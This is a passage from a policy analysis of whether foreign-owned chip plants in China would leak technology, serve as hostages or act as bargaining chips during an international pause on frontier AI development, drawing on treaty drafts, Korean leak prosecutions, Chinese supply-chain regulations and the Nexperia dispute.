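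The draft doesn't restrict members from transferring machines for other chips to each other. But an etching machine for Xi'an may be much the same as one for an AI chip fab, so the annex would have to classify machines either by type or by destination. If it classified them by type, Washington could still refuse a machine for Xi'an, much as it can under the annual licences. Beijing could also block machines for Samsung's fabs in Korea, which it can't do today.

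The treaty would also restrict research that advances the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components". That could stop SK Hynix from developing a better DRAM process at Wuxi. It probably wouldn't stop the company from installing a process it already runs in Korea, because that is engineering rather than research. The new machines might still need approval.

Taiwan needs a separate inspection arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but Beijing doesn't accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose one modeled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar declaration about the AI treaty and open its fabs to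 inspection. TSMC's Nanjing plant wouldn't need this arrangement, since Beijing could admit inspectors itself. TSMC would then face inspections under different legal arrangements in Taiwan and Nanjing, and China would have a veto in the council that oversees both.

If China later left the treaty, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could then lose their machines because of Beijing's decision, and the withdrawal clause doesn't mention compensation. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only four months' notice, based on how quickly a rival could build a large data centre. Even an upgrade takes longer than four months, so most of the machines would still be in China when the treaty stopped binding it.

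### A pause that China stays out of

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A coalition that paused without China would therefore have to slow China down to make the pause last, most obviously by withholding chips and the tools to make them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a formal version of this called a Secure Chips Agreement. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet international safeguards on frontier AI. The agreement would build on existing export controls, which also cover inputs such as design software and EUV machines, and auditors could check suppliers from fabs to data centres. States that met the safeguards could buy chips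 and keep training, so the agreement alone wouldn't be a pause, but the suppliers could make a training cap one of the conditions.

The agreement Belfield proposes would cover only state-of-the-art AI chips, which are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and "the very advanced equipment needed to produce them". None of the four plants makes such chips or has EUV machines, so the agreement would leave them roughly as they are.

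A long pause might push the coalition to go further. Belfield's plan relies on chips going out of date quickly, so that buyers have to keep buying new ones. If the coalition stopped improving its own AI systems, China would be trying to catch up with systems that stayed the same, and the chips it already had would stay useful for longer. Belfield also accepts that denying states chips gives them a reason to build their own supply chains, though the paper expects that to take years if not decades. Both points would make the coalition more concerned about chipmaking inside China, including at plants its own firms run.

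Koopmanschap and Barten start from the broader principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They would track every new AI chip and, by default, not allow chips or chipmaking equipment to be sent to anyone outside the agreement. They would also halt production at any fab that inspectors can't track, a rule they take from Scher and colleagues. They expect this to work today because nobody could build a fab for frontier AI chips in secret.

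Enforcing a pause requires the power to halt production, and inspectors could not order a factory in China to stop if China had stayed out. The coalition could only withhold supplies from Chinese companies such as YMTC and CXMT and wait. It could also put pressure on Samsung's Xi'an plant through its owner, because Seoul can give orders to Samsung. Beijing might forbid Samsung's local managers to obey, but the coalition would still have some influence over who runs the plant and what it makes.

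The draft treaty is stricter than Belfield towards states that don't join. Members would normally refuse to export AI chips, or the machines that make them, to those states. They would need authorisation to export other advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and the technical body would track the shipments. For the four plants, this would be much like the present licences. The draft doesn't address sales that a member's company makes inside a non-member state, such as Samsung selling NAND from its Xi'an plant to a Chinese phone maker. If those sales counted as exports to China, the plants would need permission to sell to local customers.

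### What the coalition could do with the plants

In either case, the coalition could keep the plants running under inspection. Suppliers would keep shipping parts and machines, and in return the owners would show inspectors what they make and who buys it. The old VEU programme worked partly this way. If China had joined the pause, it would already have agreed to inspections in principle. If it hadn't, Beijing could turn the inspectors away, and the coalition would have to rely on the companies' own records.

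A stricter option is to freeze the plants' technology. The owners could get spare parts and like-for-like replacements, but nothing that would let them make a newer generation of chip. The annual licences could already do this if Washington held to its stated policy. A freeze would limit what Chinese engineers learn from the plants, but it wouldn't reduce how many wafers the plants process.

The coalition could also phase out the plants. It would keep supplying parts but refuse to replace worn-out machines, and the owners would move production elsewhere as they opened new fabs. SK Hynix has little spare cleanroom space elsewhere, so it would lose sales in a quick phase-out. A slow one would give Beijing years to respond and let local rivals hire the plants' staff over the same period.

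Finally, the coalition could cut the plants off by stopping machines, parts, software, materials and engineers' visits all at once. Washington would need Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. A cut-off would take effect faster than the other options, but it would be hard to reverse once staff had left and machines had stood idle. It would also leave the coalition with little else to threaten the plants with.

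### Whether the owners' staff could verify compliance

Some of the evidence about a plant could come from its staff, its parent company and its toolmakers rather than from official inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and they list AI chip production among the things these could verify. Some managers and engineers at the four plants, unlike those at YMTC, answer to a company in a coalition state. They know how many wafers the plant starts and which machines arrive or leave. Much of this data presumably also reaches head office in Korea or Taiwan, where officials could ask for it without entering China. Toolmakers' service engineers would notice if a machine had moved.

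Such reports would be useful even if China had joined the pause. Under the draft treaty, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the governing council, so Beijing could veto one at a plant in China, but it would have no veto over what engineers tell head office. Staff reports would also cost little, which may help a pause last. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation can be sustained for almost 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved, but can't be sustained at all if the cost is doubled.

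Relying on the plants' workers and owners for information has serious limits. Most of the workers are Chinese, and Beijing could punish them for passing on information. The draft treaty would shield whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, but those rules would bind China only if it joined. The owners have a commercial reason to play down problems, because they could lose their licence over a bad report.

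Staff can also see only their own plant. A Samsung engineer can confirm that Xi'an still makes only NAND, but can't tell whether a Chinese lab is training a banned model. The staff might be most useful as a warning. If Beijing expelled the foreign managers or cut the plant's data links to head office, the coalition would know at once that the owner was losing control.

### Defining a leak, a hostage and a bargaining chip

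The plants are a leak if they give China AI computing or chipmaking ability that the pause is meant to withhold and that China would otherwise lack. Samsung's sale of drives to a data centre adds nothing to what China can do if YMTC would have sold it the same drives. Chips, machines and skills can all leak. A chip adds computing power for a few years, but an engineer who moves to CXMT may improve Chinese DRAM for much longer.

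The plants are hostages if Beijing can weaken the pause by threatening them. This works only if Seoul or Taipei fears losing a plant more than it values the measure Beijing wants it to drop. Beijing must also be able to carry out the threat with little enough harm to itself that others believe it would.

The plants give the coalition leverage if it can get something from China by promising to keep supplying them or threatening to stop. For this to work, China must value the plants more than what the coalition asks for in return, and the coalition must be able to bear its own losses if it carries out the threat. China must also believe the promise, so an offer of supplies gives the coalition little leverage if Beijing expects Congress to withdraw it a year later.

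| | China has joined the pause | China has stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak | Chips, machines or skills from the plants reach undeclared production, or would help China make AI chips faster after withdrawing | The plants add to China's AI computing or chipmaking while the coalition is trying to slow both |
| Hostage | Beijing threatens the plants to get weaker inspections or a milder response to a violation | Beijing threatens the plants to keep South Korea or Taiwan from enforcing the controls |
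| Bargaining chip | The coalition keeps the plants supplied as long as China stays in and complies | The coalition offers supplies, or threatens to stop them, to get China to accept limits on training |

More than one of these can be true of the same plant. If both sides would lose heavily from a plant stopping, each can use it to threaten the other. A plant that leaks a lot may also be the one China most wants to keep. The coalition could then ask for more in return for supplying it, but would take a greater risk by leaving it running.

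## The view that the plants leak technology to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the 2025 revocation as closing a loophole. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, promised to close others, "particularly those that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage".

This is mainly a complaint about unfair competition. The press release doesn't say that any of the plants passed technology to a Chinese company. In June 2025, a White House official had described the possible revocation as "just laying the groundwork" in case the trade truce with Beijing fell apart, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The MATCH Act's sponsors in Congress evidently see Chinese-owned fabs as the bigger problem, since their bill exempts the four plants.

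A stronger argument than the one BIS made is that Chinese engineers trained at these plants can later join Chinese rivals. Samsung and SK Hynix bring machines to Xi'an and Wuxi that US rules largely deny to YMTC and CXMT. They teach Chinese engineers to use them and spend months with those engineers raising the share of working chips. A US licence can limit the machines, but it can't take back what an engineer has learned. Better DRAM know-how would also help China make HBM for AI chips.

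Technology could leave a plant through departing engineers, copied documents, machines, or local suppliers that learn by serving the plant. South Korean courts have heard cases on several major leaks to China. Those cases support this view only if the knowledge passed through a plant in China, because closing Xi'an or Wuxi would not stop someone from copying a recipe in Korea.

### How Samsung's DRAM process reached CXMT

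Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, on its 18 nm DRAM process and finished it in 2016, the year CXMT started up. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* explains that a chipmaker records such a process in a process recipe plan, which lists about 600 steps and the equipment settings for each. Prosecutors say CXMT planned from the start to obtain Samsung's recipe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that prosecutors describe a plan called Project Hefei, with targets of September 2016 for getting the recipe and October for hiring key Samsung engineers.

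CXMT based its first recipe on what its former Samsung staff could remember, and the result was poor. Then an engineer called Park joined. Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016, before leaving Samsung. 채 (2026) reports in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* that, according to Jeon, another former Samsung employee at CXMT, the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe after Park arrived and hardly changed the order of the steps again. Park is now hiding in China and is wanted by Interpol.

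Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung, where the work included estimating equipment costs. On 22 April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison (Reuters, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026). Jeon denied the charges throughout the trial, then confessed on appeal in September and testified to being "100%" sure that the recipe was Samsung's. Jeon inferred this partly from CXMT's purchase of 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018, arguing that no company would risk that much without a proven recipe. An appeals court apparently cut the sentence to five years in October.

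Kim, a former Samsung department head, received a seven-year prison sentence, which was reduced to six years on appeal. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and on 23 April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim to six years and four months, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

Six more former CXMT employees are awaiting a verdict due on 17 February 2027. *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형* (진, 2026) reports that prosecutors have asked for prison terms of three to 15 years. One defendant's lawyer argues that no email, message or file record shows the client handling the stolen data. Another lawyer says that the client drew diagrams only as far as step 309 and that nobody tested them in manufacturing. Most defendants in the wider affair say they didn't know about any stolen recipe and built the process from their combined experience.

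This technology left from Korea. Samsung's only large chip plant in China makes NAND, so it had no DRAM process to leak.

The dispute over how CXMT developed its DRAM process still matters for Wuxi, where SK Hynix makes DRAM. If the prosecutors are right, even experienced engineers needed written notes to reproduce the process, so SK Hynix could prevent most of the damage by guarding its documents. If the defendants are right, a large enough group of engineers can rebuild a process from memory, and searching them as they leave the factory wouldn't prevent it.

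The case also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to put a stolen recipe into production. CXMT was making 19 nm DRAM in volume by late 2019, and 채 dates its mass production of 18 nm DRAM to 2023. These dates suggest a lag of three to seven years from when Park copied the notes. CXMT has far more experience now and would probably learn a new process faster.

### The planned copy of the Xi'an plant

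On 12 June 2023, prosecutors in Suwon charged Choi Jinseog, a former executive at Samsung and SK Hynix, and six others with using stolen Samsung designs to plan a chip factory in Xi'an. The site was 1.5 km from Samsung's plant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Executive for Replicating Samsung Electronics' Semiconductor Factory in China*. Choi had recruited more than 200 people from the two companies.

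The designs were for the building and its production lines. They included data on keeping a cleanroom free of impurities, and a layout showing where each of the eight core processes goes and how much space it needs. Prosecutors valued them at 300 billion to several trillion won. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn had agreed to invest about 8 trillion won in the project. It spent only 7 or 8 billion won a year in 2018 and 2019 before it stopped, and the project collapsed.

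The secrets allegedly leaked through Samsung's suppliers, although the location suggests a leak from Samsung's Xi'an plant. In a sealed indictment, prosecutors accuse Choi of using Samsung's supplier network to get the secrets after winning a contract with Foxconn in 2018, as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported. They also charged an employee of an inspection company with disclosing the plant's blueprint, according to TechPowerUp.

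Choi denies the charges, arguing that the planned site was for early test production of DRAM and differed substantially from Samsung's nearby NAND plant (Silicon UK's *Trial Begins Of Samsung Executive Accused Of Stealing Chip Secrets*). Press reports don't make clear which Samsung factory the drawings showed. If they showed the Xi'an plant, contractors had them only because Samsung had built there. That would give the leak view some support, though less than if Chinese staff had taken secrets out of the plant.

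Choi also faces trial over Chengdu Gaozhen, a chipmaker he founded in 2020 with 400 billion won from a Chinese local government. Prosecutors say that stolen Samsung technology cut its development time from the usual four or five years to 18 months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China*. The company made prototypes but reportedly failed at mass production, even with Korean specialists and public money. Neither trial appears to have reached a verdict yet.

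### Leaks from SK Hynix's Shanghai office

Two leaks started in China, at an SK Hynix office in Shanghai. In 2022 a Chinese employee who advised corporate customers there printed about 4,000 pages of technical documents and then joined Huawei, which designs AI chips. The pages covered high-k metal gates, which reduce current leakage in DRAM transistors.

A Korean court sentenced her to 18 months in November 2024. It found that the Shanghai branch had poor security and that it was unclear whether she had used the material at Huawei, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Employee at SK Hynix Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. An appeals court raised the sentence to five years in May 2025. The Supreme Court upheld it that August (Bizhankook's *Lured by a Sweet Job Offer…*).

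The second employee, a Korean posted to the same office, photographed about 5,900 pages on image sensors and used some of them in job applications to Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon and other firms. The Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* reports that an appeals court upheld an 18-month sentence in August 2026.

These cases show that having staff in China creates a risk, but neither employee needed a fab to get the documents. The second employee took them from the company's internal document system. SK Hynix would probably keep a sales office in Shanghai even if it closed Wuxi and Dalian.

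None of the prosecutions described here began with a leak from the production floor of any of the four plants. That is only weak evidence that the plants are secure, because such leaks may never reach a Korean court. Police caught the employee who joined Huawei only because she flew to the Korean island of Jeju on holiday in April 2024, 21 months after leaving the country. A Chinese engineer who moves from Wuxi to CXMT and never visits Korea is unlikely to be tried there, and an engineer who takes no documents may not have committed a crime.

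### Machines and local suppliers

A Chinese company could learn from the plants' machines by moving one to its own fab or taking one apart, but none of these cases involves either. Moving a large machine secretly would be difficult because it needs its maker's parts and engineers. Studying one in place would be easier, but YMTC has had other ways to learn how the machines work. It already has foreign machines of its own, and US toolmakers had engineers working in its fab until October 2022.

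Know-how about building the machines has also leaked through hiring. Bizhankook describes CXMT hiring engineers from several Korean equipment firms to develop its own furnaces for DRAM production. The account is partly dramatised, so its details may not all be accurate.

Chip technology has leaked to China through Korean suppliers. In 2023 a court found employees of an SK Hynix supplier guilty of passing DRAM secrets to China, including the high-k metal gate technology and a recipe for a cleaning solution (Daum's *Supplier's employees found guilty of pirating SK hynix chip technology to China*). The supplier had obtained them through its business with SK Hynix between 2018 and 2020. In the CXMT case, a former employee of one of Samsung's partner companies also went to prison for helping Kim pass on an equipment maker's design data (The Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak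 to China'*).

Chinese suppliers can learn from the plants without breaking any law. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, are testing AMEC's etching machines. A toolmaker needs demanding customers to show it where its machines fall short, and these two leading memory companies are among the most demanding. AMEC can then use what it learns to improve the machines it sells to YMTC and CXMT. This may be the most plausible way the plants are helping China's chip industry today, although no published evidence shows how much AMEC has learned. US pressure is partly responsible, since it prompted the tests.

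| Case | What left | Where it left from | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Jeon, Samsung to CXMT | 18 nm DRAM process | Korea | Prison terms for both in April 2026; Jeon's apparently cut in October |
| Six former CXMT employees | The same process (alleged) | Korea | Verdict due February 2027 |
| Choi, planned factory in Xi'an | Samsung plant designs (alleged) | Samsung's supplier network | No verdict reported |
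| Choi, Chengdu Gaozhen | Samsung process technology (alleged) | Probably Korea | No verdict reported |
| SK Hynix employee to Huawei | DRAM transistor documents | Shanghai office | Five years, final in August 2025 |
| SK Hynix employee applying to HiSilicon | Image-sensor documents | Shanghai office | 18 months, upheld in August 2026 |
| SK Hynix supplier | DRAM technology and a cleaning recipe | A supplier to SK Hynix | Guilty verdict in 2023 |

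### Safeguards in Korea, Taiwan and the companies

South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies", which includes DRAM and NAND processes at 30 nm and below. A company needs government approval to export a listed technology it developed with state research money. If it funded the work itself, it must notify the government, which can block the transfer on national security grounds. These rules cover what Samsung and SK Hynix may send to their Chinese plants. Once a process is running in Wuxi with permission, local engineers know it legitimately, and the South Korean government has little power over where they work next.

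The law can also lag behind the technology. The Korean employee who applied to HiSilicon had taken material on hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips that is relevant to future HBM. Of everything he took, this was probably the most useful for AI chips, but the court acquitted him on the hybrid bonding charge because the technique did not fully meet the official definition of "advanced technology".

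Taiwan reviews chip companies' investments in China and has required their fabs there to stay at least one generation behind those at home. TSMC's Nanjing plant started production at 16 nm in 2018, when TSMC was already making 7 nm chips in Taiwan. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has set prison terms of up to 12 years for stealing core technology on behalf of China or other hostile powers. In July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two former employees sentenced to prison for leaking TSMC's secrets, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)).

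SK Hynix bans USB drives, records who prints each document and what it contains, and investigates when an employee who is about to leave starts printing more than usual. Its internal audits helped uncover both Shanghai leaks, but only after the documents had been taken. Audits are more useful for prosecuting leaks than for recovering secrets, and they can't detect what employees remember.

SK Hynix does the EUV step for Wuxi's chips in Korea, which gives it some extra protection because CXMT can't buy EUV machines. An engineer who knew everything done at Wuxi would still have to replace that step with several passes on an older machine. This is difficult but possible, as the American memory maker Micron made its 1a generation without EUV.

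### Chris Miller's reply

When Washington announced the restrictions on the plants, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, told Reuters in The Standard's report that the move "risks opening market space for Chinese firms" unless the United States also took further steps against YMTC and CXMT. If Samsung can't upgrade Xi'an, its Chinese customers may buy their next generation of drives from YMTC, which can spend the profits on better technology. The report noted that Chinese toolmakers could also gain by filling the gaps that American equipment leaves.

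Restrictions meant to protect SK Hynix's know-how could also make the leak worse by pushing engineers towards its rival CXMT. Engineers at a growing plant have reason to stay. If the coalition froze or ran down Wuxi, there would be few promotions and some staff would lose their jobs, while CXMT would still be hiring.

Events since 2025 provide little evidence for or against Miller's warning. YMTC has overtaken Samsung in the Chinese NAND market, but Washington has let Samsung keep upgrading its Xi'an plant, so US policy is unlikely to be the main reason.

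The reply is also conditional, so it is a weaker objection to a pause than to the 2025 revocation. A coalition trying to slow China's AI development would almost certainly restrict YMTC and CXMT as well. Both still depend on foreign machines, so they would find it harder to expand into any gap that Samsung and SK Hynix left. The market argument is strongest if the coalition restricts its own companies first, perhaps because that is easier, and restricts the Chinese ones later or not at all.

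### What would show a leak that matters to a pause

A leak from SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi would matter most. CXMT wants to make HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips, and SK Hynix's 1a process could help it make better DRAM for those stacks. Leaks from the NAND plants in Xi'an and Dalian would help China less, because NAND doesn't limit the production of AI chips and YMTC already makes advanced NAND. A leak from TSMC's Nanjing plant would also help less, because the Chinese foundry SMIC already makes finer chips than that plant does.

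How much a leak from Wuxi matters depends on how long the pause lasts. If CXMT needed even three years to turn stolen know-how into mass production, a theft today would come too late to affect a pause of one or two years. In a ten-year pause, the same theft could matter a great deal, since China might use the extra HBM for most of that time. Closing the plant wouldn't undo a leak that happened before the pause began.

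SK Hynix could provide some of the evidence, since it should know how many process engineers leave Wuxi each year and could often find out where they go. A few resignations spread across departments wouldn't mean much. It would be much more worrying if CXMT hired a whole group of engineers who knew the manufacturing steps it was struggling with, and its yield (the share of chips that work) then improved within a year or so.

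Analysts can also cut open CXMT's chips and compare them with SK Hynix's. A close match would suggest copying, but it wouldn't show where the copying happened, because SK Hynix developed the process in Korea. Wuxi's production plan has to allow for sending wafers to Korea for the EUV step, so a CXMT document with traces of that transfer would be better evidence and would point to the Chinese plant. To trace machines, the coalition could check serial numbers against toolmakers' service records.

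Even proof of a leak from Wuxi wouldn't show that closing the plant would help. CXMT got Samsung's recipe by hiring people from Korea, and prosecutors say some of them earned three to five times their Samsung salaries. If CXMT can still hire SK Hynix's engineers in Korea, closing Wuxi would make the same knowledge more expensive to get but wouldn't keep it out of China. The case for closing the plant would be much stronger if CXMT had tried and failed to recruit that expertise in Korea, then got it from Wuxi.

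## The view that the plants are hostages

Beijing, like SK Hynix, could close the Wuxi plant. It could also block the plant's exports, cut its power, send in inspectors every week or take it over. It could do the same to the plants in Xi'an, Dalian and Nanjing. On the hostage view, Seoul and Taipei know this and so would hesitate to join a pause imposed on China.

The plants' owners have a lot to lose in China. Samsung has invested about 30 trillion won ($21 billion) in its Chinese sites, which include a packaging plant in Suzhou, and SK Hynix has invested about 35 trillion won, according to Daum's *Samsung, SK hynix on edge over ailing Chinese fabs*. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* reports that around a quarter of SK Hynix's staff work in China. The company's Chinese sales subsidiaries brought in 24.3% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 19.7%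 in 2025, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing. Beijing could therefore threaten SK Hynix's factories and its sales at the same time.

A pause would need South Korea's cooperation, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM and controls on AI hardware would have a large gap without them. Beijing might not have to shut any plants to weaken that cooperation. It could tell Seoul privately that exports from Samsung's Xi'an plant were under review, and Seoul might then ask Washington for a delay or enforce the rules loosely.

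Analysts have described Korean chipmakers in these terms for years, though not with an AI pause in mind. In 2021, when SK Hynix's plan to modernise its Wuxi plant stalled, The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix's Advanced Modernization at Chinese Factory Stalled... Partners 'Watch Closely'* reported fears that either Washington or Beijing would hold Korean companies hostage to put pressure on the other. Wilson Center's *CHIP on the Shoulder* predicts political pressure from both sides as long as Korean firms stay heavily invested in China. In The Star's *US-China tech war* (2022), an expert familiar with Seoul's policies said the government wanted a delicate balance between its two big trading partners while helping Samsung and SK Hynix stay out of the conflict.

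*Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the consultancy Rhodium Group, comes closest to describing this mechanism. It describes Beijing as retaliating quickly after Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024, to dissuade US partners from adopting matching controls. On the hostage view, Beijing would respond to a pause in the same way, but Rhodium was writing about Chinese retaliation in general, including China's hold on critical materials.

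### China's legal powers over the plants

Beijing already had several laws it could use against a foreign chipmaker, and it added two sets of regulations in April 2026. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government punish organisations that draw up or carry out what it regards as discriminatory measures against China. The government can freeze their property in the country and forbid anyone there to deal with them. Implementing rules from March 2025 specify that this property includes shareholdings. The government could therefore freeze Samsung's stake in the company that runs its Xi'an plant, without sending anyone to the site.

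The regulations on industrial and supply-chain security, which took effect on 7 April 2026, apply more directly to the plants. They let officials investigate a foreign company that breaks off normal transactions with Chinese parties, and then restrict its trade and investment in China. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), a client note from an American law firm, suggests that this could cover a company that refuses to sell to Chinese customers because foreign export controls forbid it. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, from a Chinese law firm, warns that even moving a production line out of China might count. If the coalition phased out the plants slowly, the owners could face an investigation as soon as they started.

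In an emergency that affects a critical sector, the State Council, China's cabinet, can also organise production and supply, and companies must cooperate. Beijing could use this power to keep the Wuxi plant running on Chinese terms, with SK Hynix as its nominal owner. The government has not yet clarified which sectors are critical, but Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* names integrated circuits among the technological bottlenecks that the rules target.

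The same regulations could make it harder to inspect a pause. Officials can act against anyone who gathers supply-chain information in breach of Chinese law, so a Samsung engineer who reported Xi'an's output through head office might be at risk. Officials can also stop people who disobey the government's countermeasures from leaving the country, so Korean managers at Wuxi who disobeyed could literally become hostages. Debevoise singles out these exit bans as a danger for foreign staff.

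Six days later the State Council published regulations against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". Once the Ministry of Justice identifies a foreign measure as such, nobody may implement it or help to, and Chinese parties it harms can sue. American licences for tools in Xi'an are meant to apply outside the United States. If the ministry named them, Samsung's Chinese subsidiary would have to break either the licence terms or Chinese law, unless it got a waiver. Beijing would probably avoid naming them, since the plant needs the tools.

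In June the Commerce Ministry added 22 articles on how to conduct supply-chain investigations, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026). Much about the rules is still vague. Debevoise notes that the April regulations leave several key terms undefined and that Beijing has seldom used its older powers. Companies can't easily plan around vague rules, which may suit a government that wants them to be cautious. White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* suggests that firms prepare for dawn raids.

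China's most concrete power over any of the four plants comes from the conditions its competition regulator set when it approved SK Hynix's purchase of Dalian. The company must keep prices reasonable, maintain output and help competitors enter the Chinese market for data-centre drives. SK Hynix expected the pricing condition to limit how far it could raise NAND prices in China in 2026, a year of strong demand. The conditions run for five years from December 2021, after which the company may apply for a waiver and the regulator decides whether to grant it. SK Hynix may therefore be seeking Beijing's approval at about the time its American licence needs renewing.

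| Power | What Beijing could do with it | Use in the chip industry so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Stop a plant's products from leaving China | Nexperia's Dongguan plant, October 2025 |
| Merger conditions | Constrain prices and output | Dalian, since December 2021 |
| Cybersecurity review | Bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying a firm's chips | Micron, May 2023 (its sales, not a plant) |
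| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and 2025 rules | Freeze an owner's shares and other property | No reported government action against a chip plant |
| April 2026 regulations | Investigate, restrict trade, direct production in an emergency | No reported government action against a chip plant |

### Nexperia, September 2025 to November 2026

Nexperia, once part of Philips, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that the US blacklisted in December 2024. Nexperia makes about 70% of its chips in Europe but packages them in China, where its main plant is in Dongguan.

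On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It feared the company's know-how would leak to Wingtech. The next day a business court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is Wingtech's controlling shareholder, and put Wingtech's stake under a trustee, according to Caixin's *Wingtech Demands Return of Nexperia Control After Dutch Freeze Pause* (2025).

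Beijing answered on 4 October by banning exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations. According to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, by 20 October staff in China had reportedly been sent letters telling them to take orders only from the Chinese side of the business. The Chinese unit then resumed sales, but only within China and only in yuan. On 26 October the Dutch side stopped sending it wafers, citing unpaid bills.

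Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Their European trade association said some had only enough for a few days. Honda stopped its assembly plant in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October.

The pressure partly worked. On 30 October the United States agreed to suspend for a year a new rule that would have extended its blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms, including Nexperia. China began to grant exemptions from the export ban in early November. On 19 November the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended the government's order, so a ban on one company's exports had helped to make an allied government retreat within seven weeks. It is hard to say how much the Nexperia dispute influenced the American concession, because the rule affected many other Chinese companies and the American and Chinese governments were negotiating over trade as a whole.

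Beijing did not get Nexperia back for Wingtech. The minister's decision did not affect the court's order, a point Calatayud and Kirby (2025) added in a correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*. On 11 February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended.

Both sides have since sued. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of control. It accused Nexperia and its managers of carrying out discriminatory Dutch measures, wording close to that of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that in August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's shares in four of its Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect daily operations. In early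 November, Nexperia sued in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

As of mid-November Nexperia was in effect two companies. The court-appointed officials who oversee it say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for the lost supply. On 11 November the Amsterdam court confirmed that the officials may sound out new investors. It also ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with fines of up to €300 million if it does. Wingtech says the ruling has no force in China.

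The dispute has badly hurt Wingtech. Its revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

### What carries over to the four plants

At Nexperia, the Chinese government was defending a Chinese owner, so managers at the Dongguan plant could ignore headquarters in Nijmegen and still be obeying the parent company. Managers at the Wuxi plant would have to disobey SK Hynix itself, and there would be no Chinese parent to step in and pay salaries. Beijing would also find it harder to justify its actions to other investors, because this time it would be the one taking a foreign company's property.

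Dongguan also does simpler work. It packages chips made elsewhere, and by December 2025 the Chinese unit said it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. The four plants make chips, which is much harder, so a breakaway management would have more trouble keeping them running.

An export ban would avoid most of these problems. Beijing would only have to stop NAND at the border, without taking over Samsung's Xi'an plant or finding anyone to run it. It could later grant exemptions to governments that cooperated. In the meantime, Samsung might sell more of the plant's output inside China, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did, and Chinese buyers would welcome that in a memory shortage. A ban on exports from Dalian would directly affect the United States, because Solidigm gets all its NAND there. If Beijing ever uses the plants as hostages, it is more likely to start with an export ban than with seizure.

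Such a ban becomes less effective as customers find other suppliers. Volkswagen had lined up alternatives to Nexperia's chips by early November 2025. Memory buyers would take longer because the industry has little spare cleanroom space. Even so, the threat of a ban could delay the start of a pause but might have much less effect on one already in its third year.

### The fight over Arm's China unit

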